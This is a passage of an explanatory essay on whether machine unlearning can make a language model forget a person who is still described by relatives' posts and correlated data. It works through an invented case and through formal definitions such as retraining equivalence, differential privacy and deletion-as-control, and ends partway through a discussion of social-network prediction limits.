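# Whether a language model can forget a person whom other people's data still describe

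## What it would mean for a model to forget a person

Machine unlearning is the study of how to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Much of the early motivation came from privacy law. People in the European Union and some other places can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn from very large collections of text that contain a lot of personal data. But some of what a model can output about a private individual comes from text other people wrote, such as a brother's posts, a local newspaper, or medical articles about people with a similar history. Whether a model can forget someone while those texts stay in its training data depends partly on how models store information and partly on what forgetting means.

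### How a language model holds information

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. At the start of training, its predictions are close to random. The training procedure gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a trained model tends to complete with "right", "around" or "back".

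According to OpenAI, the models keep no copies of their training text. That is accurate about the format in which they store information, but models can still reproduce some passages word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies such passages in Pythia, a family of small open models. It counts a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produces the next 32 exactly. Models can memorize only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. The paper distinguishes what a model holds about a specific dataset from generalization, which is what the model has learned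 about the process that produces such data.

A model's parameters have no equivalent of a database row. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, write that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete a particular training example from them. One reason is that memorized text can depend on the same parts of the model as ordinary language ability. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 simple stories plus 100 stories that they repeated 128 times each. In a comparison run, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then switched off the neurons they found responsible for the repeated material. This did comparatively little harm to the model when the stories had random strings attached, but natural stories, which are much more like a personal blog, were harder to remove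 without damaging its general performance.

The evidence is mixed. Eichin and colleagues removed memorization from already trained Pythia models by changing a small set of influential parameters. Ghosal and colleagues devised a training method that collects the memorized part of each repeated text in designated neurons. Dropping those neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and unseen text. But a developer would have to adopt that method before training, and both results concern the recall of particular passages, which is only part of what a model can output about a person.

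### What an erasure request asks for

An erasure request is a demand that an organisation delete personal data about the person making the request. The right to make one goes back to a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Google's search results, and is now in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with exceptions. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a search engine can comply. Either the source page is taken down and the index entry lapses, or the page stays up and the search engine delists the link. Neither works for a language model, because deleting a page from the training dataset has no effect until the developer next trains a model, and the parameters contain no list of links to edit.

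In practice, a developer may instead offer to keep personal information out of a model's responses. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a procedure for doing this with certain information, though OpenAI does not promise on that page to change the model's parameters. The applicant sends proof of identity, links to chats in which the information appeared, and reasons why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. OpenAI weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may decline it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 in whole or in part. That figure covers deletion requests in general, so it is a poor guide to how many people want a model to stop describing them.

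### Mara Lind and her family

Mara Lind, an invented person, teaches music in Gothenburg and writes a blog under her own name about her pupils' concerts and the pear trees in her garden. She never writes about her family or her health. Her brother Jonas posts about the family on a public page. He names her, mentions her move to Gothenburg, and describes the birthday party the two of them gave for their mother, Eva. Eva has written one long post on a patients' forum about living with Huntington's disease, which each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting. Her post does not mention her children. A developer trains a language model on all of these texts, among billions of others, and Mara later asks the developer to erase her.

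The blog is Mara's *own data*, text or records that she wrote or supplied. Jonas's posts are *third-party mentions*, data from others that name or identify her. Eva's post is *correlated data*, data about other people that do not mention Mara but let someone infer facts about her.

No document in the training data states that Mara has a raised risk of Huntington's disease. A model could infer it by combining Jonas's posts, which identify Eva as Mara's mother, with Eva's post, which connects Eva with the disease, and any medical reference that gives the odds of inheriting it. Bogen and colleagues use the term "latent information" for what a model can produce in this way although it is absent from the training data, and "observed information" for what the data contain explicitly. Correlated data can also come from people who are not relatives. In one of their examples, a developer has retrained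 a model without a person's records, but records of many similar people remain. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model's output reveals the person's health status.

### Three meanings of forgetting

Mara's request could have any of three aims.

*Removal* means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters. If the developer trains a new model from scratch without Mara Lind's blog, the removal of her own data is complete, because the blog never influenced the new parameters. Yet a user who asks where she lives may still get the answer Gothenburg, which the model can learn from Jonas's posts. Her risk of Huntington's disease also remains as easy to infer as before, because the blog played no part in that inference. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, shows a similar effect. Bogen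 and colleagues report that its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World.

*Suppression* means making the model, or the system around it, less likely to output chosen information, whether or not the model still holds it. The developer might leave the model alone and add a filter that blocks every response containing the name Mara Lind. The blog's influence on the parameters would remain, so nothing would have been removed, and the developer would have to keep her name on file in order to block it. The filter can also fail when a user asks whether Jonas Lind's sister has a raised risk of an inherited disease, because a correct answer need not contain her name. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du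 and colleagues, 2026) treats deleting a record, suppressing a behaviour and changing the parameters as separate operations, and points out that a model's refusal to answer does not establish removal.

The remaining aim is to make facts about Mara impossible to infer. If the developer retrains without Jonas's and Eva's posts but keeps the blog, and no other text links Mara to Eva, then nobody can infer Mara's risk of Huntington's disease from the model alone, and the aim is met for that fact. But removal has failed because the blog still influences the parameters, and suppression has failed because the model may repeat Mara's advice on pruning pear trees under her name.

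"Impossible to infer" is too strict a standard if taken literally. A user who knows that Mara's mother has Huntington's disease can include that in the prompt, and any model capable of basic genetics will put Mara's risk of having inherited it at one in two. A workable standard must measure how much the model adds to what the user could have worked out without it.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* They trained models that handle both images and text on detailed profiles of 60 invented people, then applied unlearning methods to five of them. With one method, on a four-billion-parameter model, correct answers to direct questions about the five fell from 98.57% to 44.76%, but success at reconstructing identity-related information from clues such as relationships to other people rose from 71.11% to 75.56%. The profiles were artificial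 and the models small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But they show that direct questions can be a poor measure of what can still be recovered.

Researchers have studied this last aim the least. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% covered the other risks Mireshghallah and Li list, including a model acting as an "inference engine" about bystanders, who may never have used it.

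### Tests and baselines

Researchers have one kind of test for traces of a person's texts and another for facts about the person. *Membership inference* means judging from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given text or a given person's texts. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) summarises a strong method, LiRA, which compares the model's score on a record with the scores from reference models trained with and without that record. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled LiRA up to language models of a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It worked, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a test might indicate whether the blog was in the training data, but a negative result would not show whether the model can reveal where Mara lives.

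*Attribute inference* means deducing an undisclosed fact about a person, such as home town or health, from other information. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared such attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in missing values from what is known about a population. Attackers who could see only a model's outputs rarely learned anything they could not have learned from imputation, and most attacks worked equally well on people outside the training data. Access to the model's internals helped when the attacker knew little about the population. When the attacker had 50 records, about 24 of imputation's 100 most confident guesses about people's ethnicity were right, compared with about 50 for an attack that used the internals. These models were classifiers for tables of records, not language models, but the results still bear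 on Mara's case because much of the risk comes from correlations and does not require her own data.

The usual standard for judging unlearning is the *retraining baseline*, a model trained from scratch without the data to be unlearned. Those data are called the *forget set*, and the data the model should keep are called the *retain set*. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that this baseline usually can't be built for a large language model, because retraining costs too much and outsiders have no access to the data. It still defines the goal, provided someone has decided what belongs in the forget set.

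It is hard to decide what belongs in the forget set when the target is a person. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) includes every fact associated with the person, which for the actor Jackie Chan would include his birthplace and his films. Qiu and colleagues observe that researchers usually turn a request to forget a person back into a list of texts, but someone still has to decide which texts to list. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about photographs, asking whether the set should include only pictures of the person alone, or also family photos or pictures in which the person stands in the background.

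The three kinds of data give three possible meanings of forgetting Mara, each of which leaves out more data than the one before. *D* is all the training data, *O* is Mara's own data, *T* is third-party mentions and *C* is correlated data.

| Baseline | Data used for training | What the model could still draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Own-data baseline | *D* without *O* | Jonas's posts, Eva's post, data about similar people |
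| Named-data baseline | *D* without *O* and *T* | Eva's post, data about similar people |
| Correlated-data baseline | *D* without *O*, *T* and *C* | General knowledge, such as how Huntington's disease is inherited, and whatever a user types in |

The stronger the baseline, the harder it is to say exactly which data it excludes. The blog is easy to identify because it has an address and an owner. Finding every third-party mention of Mara means searching all of *D* for misspellings of her name and posts in which Jonas writes only "my sister", and telling her apart from other women with the same name. Correlated data has no clear limit, since almost any record about people who resemble Mara has some bearing on her. Other people also have an interest in the result. Eva, for example, may have written her post so that others with the disease would find it.

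There are four competing views of what Mara is owed. The first is that removing her own data is enough, and that what can still be inferred from Jonas's or Eva's data is not hers to erase. The second is that other people's data keep her in the model, so removing only her blog leaves much still to be removed. The third is that the parameters don't matter as long as the model stops producing text about her. The fourth is that the law should govern what anyone may infer about Mara and how they may use it, rather than require deletion. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much a model can output about someone whose own data it was not trained on, and partly about whether the harm to Mara lies in the use of her words, in what strangers can read about her, or in what they can deduce.

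## The view that removing a person's own data is enough

On this view, a model has forgotten Mara Lind once it no longer depends on her blog. It may still output that she lives in Gothenburg, or that she may have inherited Huntington's disease, but only because of Jonas's posts, Eva's post and general facts about the world, none of which Mara has a right to erase.

One argument for this view rests on who supplied the data. Mara wrote the blog, so she has a strong claim to withdraw it. Jonas wrote his own posts and may want people to read them. If Mara's request covered those posts, she could erase her brother's account of their family. Her claim over what a model infers about her is weaker still. A model that has learned from a textbook how Huntington's disease is inherited can apply that to anyone whose mother has it, including people who have never been online. Bogen and colleagues accept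 a qualified version of this argument. They write that if the complaint is that a developer used someone's data without consent, it may not matter that the model still allows inferences about that person, as long as the developer had proper consent for the training data and prompts behind those inferences.

The view is also attractive in practice because computer scientists can state exactly what it requires. A requirement that the model reveal nothing new about Mara is also easy to state, but no useful model can guarantee it.

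### Retraining equivalence

Researchers usually express the demand as *retraining equivalence*, which means that unlearning should match the retraining baseline. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, give a general form of it. Applied to Mara, it is:

Unlearn(*θ*, *O*, *D*) ≈ Learn(*D* \ *O*)

As before, *D* is all the training data and *O* is Mara's own data, so *D* \ *O* is the dataset for the own-data baseline. Learn is the training procedure, and *θ* (theta) is the model it produced from *D*. Unlearn takes this model, the data to forget and the original dataset, and returns a changed model. The sign ≈ means "has approximately the same probability distribution as".

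The formula compares distributions because training involves chance. A developer who trains twice on the same dataset can get two models with significantly different outputs, as Bogen and colleagues point out, partly because the order of the examples varies. So comparing an unlearned model's parameters with those of one retrained model can't test equivalence. Unlearning is equivalent to retraining if it produces each kind of model about as often as retraining would.

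Two numbers, *ε* (epsilon) and *δ* (delta), define "about as often". Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that the model has some property *S* after unlearning, and *Q*(*S*) the probability that it has the same property after retraining. The two distributions are close enough if, for every property *S*,

*P*(*S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × *Q*(*S*) + *δ*  and  *Q*(*S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × *P*(*S*) + *δ*

Here exp(*ε*), the number 2.718… raised to the power *ε*, limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and *δ* is a small extra allowance for rare failures. If both *ε* and *δ* are zero, the distributions are identical.

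Suppose 20% of models retrained without the blog would complete "Mara Lind lives in" with "Gothenburg" because of Jonas's data. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, the share of unlearned models that do so must lie between 18.1% and 22.1%. With *ε* = 1, it can lie anywhere from 7.4% to 54.4%. With *ε* = 3, there is hardly any guarantee, since the range is roughly 1% to 96%.

The share stays at 20% even with a perfect score, where *ε* and *δ* are both zero, because retraining equivalence does not limit how much Jonas's posts contribute. People who hold the own-data view consider this correct. Experiments with retrained models can measure the size of that contribution.

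Published definitions also differ about what has to match. According to Cohen and colleagues, some compare only the system's outputs at one moment, while others also compare its internal state. The stricter version matters if the developer keeps a copy of the blog, because the developer could train next year's model on that copy even if today's model is indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### Differential privacy

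Unlearning starts when someone asks for erasure. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that a developer builds in beforehand, for everyone in the data: adding or removing one person's records changes the probability of any output only slightly. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, state it as follows:

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

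*K* is a procedure with some randomness, such as training a model or publishing a slightly altered average. *D*₁ and *D*₂ are datasets that are identical except that one has a single extra element. *S* is any set of possible outputs, and Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] is the probability that running *K* on *D*₁ gives an output in *S*. The inequality must hold for every *S* and every such pair of datasets, whichever one has the extra element. A common looser version adds *δ* to the right-hand side, as in the previous formula.

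If the two datasets are *D* and *D* \ *O*, and *ε* is 0.1, including Mara's blog in the data makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. The same limit applies to what people do because of the output, since the blog affects their actions only through the output.

This works only if the "element" is everything Mara supplied. A developer might instead count each blog post as one element. Dwork and Naor show that for a group of *c* elements the limit grows to exp(*εc*). If the blog has 100 posts and *ε* is 0.1 for each, the limit for the whole blog is exp(10), or about 22,000, which gives Mara practically no protection.

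A model that has memorized a passage is far from meeting a useful standard. Suppose it produces a paragraph of the blog with probability 0.9, and a model trained without the blog would produce that paragraph with probability one in a billion. With *δ* at zero, *ε* would have to be at least 20.6. To get a low *ε*, developers use training methods such as DP-SGD, the best known, which limits how much each example can change the parameters at each step and adds random noise to the change.

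### A fact about someone who is not in the data

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that a useful database cannot in general meet this goal.

They illustrate the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that people regard exact height as private, and that a database gives the average height of women of various nationalities. An attacker knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals relatively little by itself, but the attacker can look up the Lithuanian average and subtract two inches to get Gross's height. This works even if Gross is not in the database.

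The proof generalizes the example. If a database is useful, its answers contain something that an outsider could not have guessed. Someone who knows the database can convert those answers into a string of random-looking bits, *r*. Let *y* be a private fact, also written in bits. The attacker receives only *y* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 0 wherever the two strings' bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. If *y* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the attacker receives 1101. Without the database, this is useless, because any other *y* could have produced it just as easily. With the database, the attacker can work out *r* and recover *y* by calculating 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. A more elaborate version of the proof covers databases that add noise to their answers but remain roughly accurate.

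Dwork and Naor call this attacker "arguably contrived", and they conclude that a privacy guarantee should be relative, not that protecting privacy is hopeless. Under differential privacy, a damaging disclosure about Gross can still occur, but the presence of her data will not cause it. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, her chance of getting cover is about the same whether or not her data is in it.

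This result is the best theoretical support for the own-data view. People use a language model to learn things from it, so the developer of a useful model cannot guarantee that users will learn nothing new about Mara, but can guarantee that her own data will make little difference.

But the theorem rules out only a blanket guarantee and does not show that a developer has to leave any particular route open. Mara's case can also differ from the height example. The database of heights contains only averages, so the attacker must already know the fact that connects them to Gross. If a user already knows that Mara's mother has Huntington's disease, the cases are alike, because the model contributes only general genetics. But if the user knows only Mara's name, the model may supply the connection from Jonas's posts.

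### Two definitions of deletion

Retraining equivalence applies to systems that take in data and produce a model. Many organisations also display people's data to each other or publish statistics about them, and cryptographers have tried to write a single definition of deletion that covers all these systems.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, require that deletion leave no trace, which they define by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a user sends data to an organisation and later asks it to delete the data, while the organisation also deals with everybody else. In the ideal world, the user never contacts the organisation. The organisation complies if its memory after the deletion, together with everything other people have seen, has nearly the same joint distribution in both worlds.

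This test is severe. The organisation must erase both the data and anything it derived from them, which Garg and colleagues say goes further than the GDPR. Even a gap in the computer's memory may count as a trace if it shows how large the deleted file was. The organisation also can't reveal the data to outsiders, because they would then have seen something that does not exist in the ideal world, so a company that hosts public blogs could never comply. For organisations that share data, Garg and colleagues suggest a modified version that requires a reasonable effort to pass on deletion requests.

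The definition also assumes that no information about a user reaches the organisation through other people. Garg and colleagues imagine a service that computes a pseudonym from each user's real name by a secret rule. A user registers under her real name, opens a second account under the pseudonym she receives, and then deletes the first account. The second account still carries information about her real name, and the service can't be expected to notice. To exclude such cases, they assume that the user sends messages only to the organisation and asks it to delete everything she sent. This assumption fails for Mara, because she talks to her brother, who then writes about her.

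Cohen and colleagues object that requiring deletion to leave no trace would rule out any service through which users learn about each other. They instead propose *deletion-as-control*, under which the controller (the organisation that holds the data) may use a person's data freely until that person requests deletion. After the request, it must be possible to explain the controller's memory without mentioning the person.

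The test again has a real and an ideal version. In the real execution, the controller exchanges messages with Mara and with an "environment", which stands for everyone else. The execution ends when the controller has processed Mara's deletion request. At that point three things are fixed: the messages *q* that everyone else sent to the controller, the random numbers *R* that the controller used, and its final memory, or *state*.

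In the ideal execution Mara is absent. A dummy environment sends the same messages *q* in the same order, regardless of how the controller replies. The controller uses different random numbers, *R*′, and ends with a memory *state*′. A mathematical device called a simulator chooses *R*′ after examining *q*, *R* and *state*. The controller passes if there is a simulator that can meet two conditions, whatever Mara and the others do:

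*state*′ = *state*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*R*′ ≈ *R*, to within *ε* and *δ*

Together, these conditions mean that other people's messages and ordinary random numbers could have produced the same memory. Without the condition on *R*′, the simulator could rely on random numbers that would almost never occur.

A toy system adapted from the paper shows how a controller can pass without deleting anything. It starts with four random bits, combines them with every message it receives using ⊕, and ignores requests for deletion. If it starts with 0110, Mara sends 1011 and Jonas sends 0001, its memory ends as 1100. It would also have ended as 1100 if it had started with 1101 and received only Jonas's message. Since the two starting values were equally likely, the final memory gives no reason to think that Mara was ever involved.

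Cohen and colleagues apply the definition to four more realistic systems.

| System | Can it leave no trace, as Garg and colleagues require? | What the controller does under deletion-as-control |
|---|---|---|
| Private cloud storage, where only the owner can download a file | Yes | Deletes the person's files |
| Public bulletin board | No, because users read each other's posts | Deletes the person's posts |
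| Machine learning in one batch: collect data, train a model, publish it | Yes | Trains with differential privacy, deletes the dataset, then ignores requests |
| Public phone directory with a weekly count of its users | No, because users look each other up | Deletes the person's listing but leaves the counts, which it computes with a strict form of differential privacy |

How the controller stores files, posts and listings also matters. Many databases mark a deleted entry with a "tombstone" instead of closing the gap, which shows that something used to be there. A sorted list has no such marks, so after a deletion it looks just as it would if nobody had ever made the entry.

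### When Bob reposts Alice's posts

Suppose Alice writes posts on a bulletin board, Bob reposts them under his own name, and Alice then asks for deletion. Deletion-as-control requires the controller to delete Alice's posts but allows it to keep Bob's. In the ideal execution, the dummy environment sends everything that Bob sent, so his messages still contain Alice's words even though she is absent. Cohen and colleagues regard this as unavoidable if other people may do as they like with Alice's data before she deletes it. They describe the definition as a comparison with a world where her data never existed but her effect on other people's data remains.

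Suppose Jonas pastes a paragraph of Mara's advice on pruning pear trees into one of his posts. A developer could delete every page of Mara's blog, satisfy the definition, and still have a model that reproduces her paragraph. The model could also still repeat anything Jonas learned from the blog and retold in his own words.

It is natural for deletion to leave Jonas's retelling in place, since the words are his. Leaving the pasted paragraph is harder to defend. If Mara has a claim to it because she wrote it, she still has that claim when it comes from Jonas's page. Someone who holds the own-data view could include exact copies in the forget set, but would have to search the whole dataset for them. Deletion-as-control does not require this, because it defines a person's data as the data that person sent.

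This view requires more deletion than a definition that Cohen and colleagues reject. Under that definition, a controller may keep any information that someone else has already seen, so the developer would not have to delete even the original of a public blog.

### Why a developer might do nothing

A developer that trains its model with differential privacy can satisfy deletion-as-control while ignoring Mara's request. The developer trains on *D*, publishes the model and deletes the dataset. In the ideal execution, the same training procedure runs on *D* \ *O*. Differential privacy guarantees that any set of possible models is almost as likely in one case as in the other. The simulator can therefore nearly always find ordinary-looking random numbers that would have produced exactly the published model from *D* \ *O*. Because the model could plausibly have been trained without Mara's blog,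 deletion-as-control doesn't require the developer to change it.

Some researchers have objected that a definition of unlearning is not well-defined if a developer can do nothing and claim to have complied. Cohen and colleagues disagree, and their reasoning is sound within limits. If training has already made one person's influence negligible, nothing needs to be done to remove it. But this holds only if *ε* is small for all of Mara's data together, and it does not apply to an ordinary model, trained without the noise and the limits. A developer that keeps *D* for its next model also still has to remove the blog from *D*.

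The guarantee also protects people one at a time. If everyone whose data went into a model asked for deletion, retraining equivalence would require a model about as useless as an untrained one. Under deletion-as-control, a differentially private model could stay as accurate as before. The developer could truthfully tell each person that their data had made almost no difference, even though the model would be useless without any of their data.

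Cohen and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the wrong result. When a company has collected data without proper consent, a regulator may want it to lose every benefit it gained from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission took this approach in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-sharing app. Cohen and colleagues write that differential privacy should not shield a company from such an order.

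### Correlated records

Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's record, but other records may reveal the same fact. If an infection always spreads to everyone in a household of ten, the number of infected people there is either 0 or 10. A health agency could publish that number with Laplace noise, the standard noise for a count, to make it differentially private at *ε* = 1. A reader who guesses "infected" whenever the published figure is above 5 would still be right about each person in the household about 99.7% of the time. Leaving out one person's record would hardly help, because the true number would still be either 0 or 9.

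Kifer and Machanavajjhala made a broader version of this objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), arguing that no method can provide both privacy and useful answers without assumptions about how the data were generated. Their examples include social networks, where Bob's joining may lead two of his friends to connect with each other. Deleting Bob's own record then leaves some effects of his participation. Mara's case has the same structure, since Jonas would not have written about her move to Gothenburg if she had not moved.

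Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that the disagreement comes from confusing causation with association. Differential privacy limits how much a single data point can causally affect the output, even when records are correlated. It does not guarantee that the output will be only weakly associated with the person, and that conclusion requires extra assumptions about the data. In the household, any one record has a limited effect on the published figure, but the figure is still closely associated with each person's health.

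This answer shows that differential privacy is a sound measure of whether a model depends on Mara's own data, and that its guarantee covers only that. The answer gives no reason to think that facts about her are hard to infer, but the own-data view does not include that claim.

In one respect, differential privacy protects Mara more than the own-data view requires. Suppose a developer trains with *ε* = 0.1 for each person, and the only people whose data bear on Mara are Mara, Jonas and Eva. By Dwork and Naor's formula for groups, removing the data of all three would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(0.3), or about 1.35. The model could therefore learn very little about where Mara lives from Jonas's posts, whereas retraining without the blog would not limit what it learns from them. However, the model would be equally bad at learning any other fact that only a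 few people had written down. The protection also weakens as the number of sources grows. If 100 people had mentioned her move, the maximum factor would be about 22,000.

### Whose data is a family photograph?

The formulas all take *O* as given, but many records concern more than one person, such as the family photos that Bogen and colleagues ask about.

Suppose that Jonas took a picture of Mara and her mother, Eva, at the birthday party and posted it on his page. If *O* contains what Mara supplied, the picture is not in *O*. If *O* contains whatever shows Mara, the picture is in *O*, and deleting it also removes a picture of Eva that Jonas may want to keep public. Text that Mara supplies can also describe other people. If she comments under the picture, "Mum was worn out by the end, and so was Jonas", her sentence is mostly about Eva and Jonas. The own-data view lets Mara, but not Eva,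 delete the comment, although it concerns Eva's health.

Privacy laws differ in which data they cover. As quoted by Garg and colleagues, California's privacy act covers information "which the business has collected from the consumer", while the GDPR covers "personal data concerning him or her". The own-data view is close to the Californian wording. The two laws would treat the birthday picture differently.

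The defenders' best reply is that a developer can at least look up the source of a record. In Cohen and colleagues' model, every message reaches the controller through a particular channel, so the controller can delete whatever came through Mara's channel without judging what it is about. This suits a service with user accounts, but it suits a language model's training data less well because, as Bogen and colleagues note, developers do not usually organise those data by source. For example, a comment that a web crawler copied from somebody else's page may no longer identify its author.

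Differential privacy partly avoids the need to decide whose the doubtful items are, provided there are few of them. With *ε* = 0.05 for each item, removing 20 photographs and comments could change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most exp(1), or about 2.7, whichever family member they belonged to. This guarantee is weak but real. It would be meaningless for someone who appears in thousands of items.

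The own-data view can also be defended on grounds of fairness. When two people share a record, any rule that lets one of them erase it takes something from the other, and it is not obvious why the person who wants it erased should always win. On this view, Mara's remedy for the picture is to ask Jonas, who supplied it and can request its deletion just as she can request the deletion of her blog. Taking it off his page would not be enough, because the developer already has a copy. Jonas would have to send the developer his own request, and if he refuses, Mara has no further claim under this view.

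## The view that other people's data keep the person in the model

Mara asked the developer to forget her because of what people could find out about her. That depends on everything in the training data, including the sources besides her blog, which she doesn't control. On the second view, the own-data view therefore misses the point of her request. Jonas can keep the birthday picture public under the own-data view, so strangers can still learn from it what Mara looks like and who her mother is.

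Deleting a person's records fully protects that person only if nobody else's records contain information about them. In practice, relatives name each other, friends often live in the same city, and children inherit diseases from their parents. Privacy rules let people control their own data, but Garcia (2019), in *Privacy beyond the individual*, asks what happens when someone can infer the same information without that data.

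Consent has a similar problem. When Jonas accepts a social network's terms, some of the consequences fall on Mara, who never agreed to anything. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* treats this as an externality, the economists' term for an effect on someone outside a transaction, and points out that terms of service let only the user exercise data protection rights. The philosopher Carissa Véliz compares privacy to climate change, which individuals can help address but can't solve separately, and writes that solutions based on individual control of personal data are "doomed to fail".

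People who hold this view need only claim that deleting Mara's data doesn't fully remove her from the model, not that it is pointless. How much of her remains is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from social networks, where researchers can see who knows whom.

### Predicting people from their contacts

The best-known figure comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2019), in which Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell report that 95% of the potential accuracy in predicting what a Twitter user will write is available from the posts of the user's contacts alone. They studied 927 people who wrote in English and had between 50 and 500 followers, along with the 15 accounts each person mentioned most often. After leaving out retweets and trying to exclude bots, they had about 30.9 million posts.

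Bagrow and colleagues did not build a system to predict posts. They estimated how well any system could guess a user's next word, starting from the *entropy* of the user's text. This is the average number of bits of information needed to specify the next word, given the words before it. An entropy of *h* bits means as much uncertainty as an even choice among 2 to the power *h* words. They estimated it with this formula:

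*h* = *N* log₂ *N* / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ*ₙ*)

*N* is the number of words in the text, and the sum covers all of them. Λ*ᵢ*, the match length at word *i*, is the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier. Suppose Mara writes "the pears are ripe" and later "the pears are small". At the second "the", the match length is 4, because she has already written "the pears are" but not "the pears are small". Repetitive text has long matches and therefore low entropy.

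*Cross-entropy* replaces Mara's earlier text with someone else's. If *A* is Mara's text and *B* is Jonas's, the match length at each of Mara's words is the length of the shortest run starting there that Jonas had not written by that time. The top of the formula becomes *N_A* log₂ *N_B*, where *N_A* and *N_B* are the lengths of the two texts. With several contacts, Bagrow and colleagues took the longest match that any of them provided. Brink et al. (2026) use the measure in *An Information-Theoretic Model for the Evolution of a Social Network* to model one network member's influence on another.

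The users' own entropies clustered around 6.6 bits, which is equivalent to an even choice among about 97 words. To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Bagrow and colleagues used Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, set out the derivation. Let Π be the probability of the most likely next word and *V* the size of the user's vocabulary. For a given Π, entropy is highest when all the other words are equally likely, so

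*h* ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*V* − 1)

The first two terms give the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term gives the maximum uncertainty about which word is correct if the guess is wrong. Π varies with what the user has just written, but the right-hand side is a concave function of Π, so the inequality also holds for the average.

With *h* = 6.6 and *V* = 5,000, the two sides are equal when Π is about 0.544. The uncertainty about whether the guess is right is then 0.99 bits, and the last term is 0.456 × 12.29, or 5.60 bits. A higher Π would make the right-hand side smaller than 6.6, so nobody could guess more than about 54% of this user's words. Bagrow and colleagues calculated this limit for each user from that user's own entropy and vocabulary, and got an average of 53%.

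They then repeated the calculation with the contacts' posts. A user's closest contact gave limits from 0% to 60%, while the user's own posts gave 40% to 70%. Eight or nine contacts together did as well as the user's own past, and ten did better. Since the data stopped at 15 contacts, Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate what more would add:

Π(*r*) = 0.608 − 0.734 / (2.320 + *r*)

Here *r* is the number of contacts. The curve reaches about 57% at 15 contacts and levels off at 60.8%. A similar curve for contacts' posts combined with the user's own posts levels off at 64.0%. Dividing 60.8 by 64.0 gives the 95%.

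| Text available for prediction | Upper limit on correct guesses |
|---|---|
| User's own earlier posts | 53% on average |
| Posts of 15 contacts | About 57%, from the fitted curve |
| Strangers' posts, extrapolated | 51.2% |
| Contacts' posts, extrapolated | 60.8% |
| Contacts' posts and the user's own, extrapolated | 64.0% |

Bagrow and colleagues conclude that when someone deletes an account, the platform potentially keeps about 95% of its achievable accuracy in predicting that person.

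### How much of the 95% is about the person

The strangers' posts in the table come from two control tests. Bagrow and colleagues swapped contacts between users at random in one, and replaced each contact's posts with random English posts from the same hour in the other. Predictability levelled off at 51.2% in both, which is 80% of the 64.0% limit. Most of the predictability that contacts provide therefore comes from the regularities of English and from people discussing the same news.

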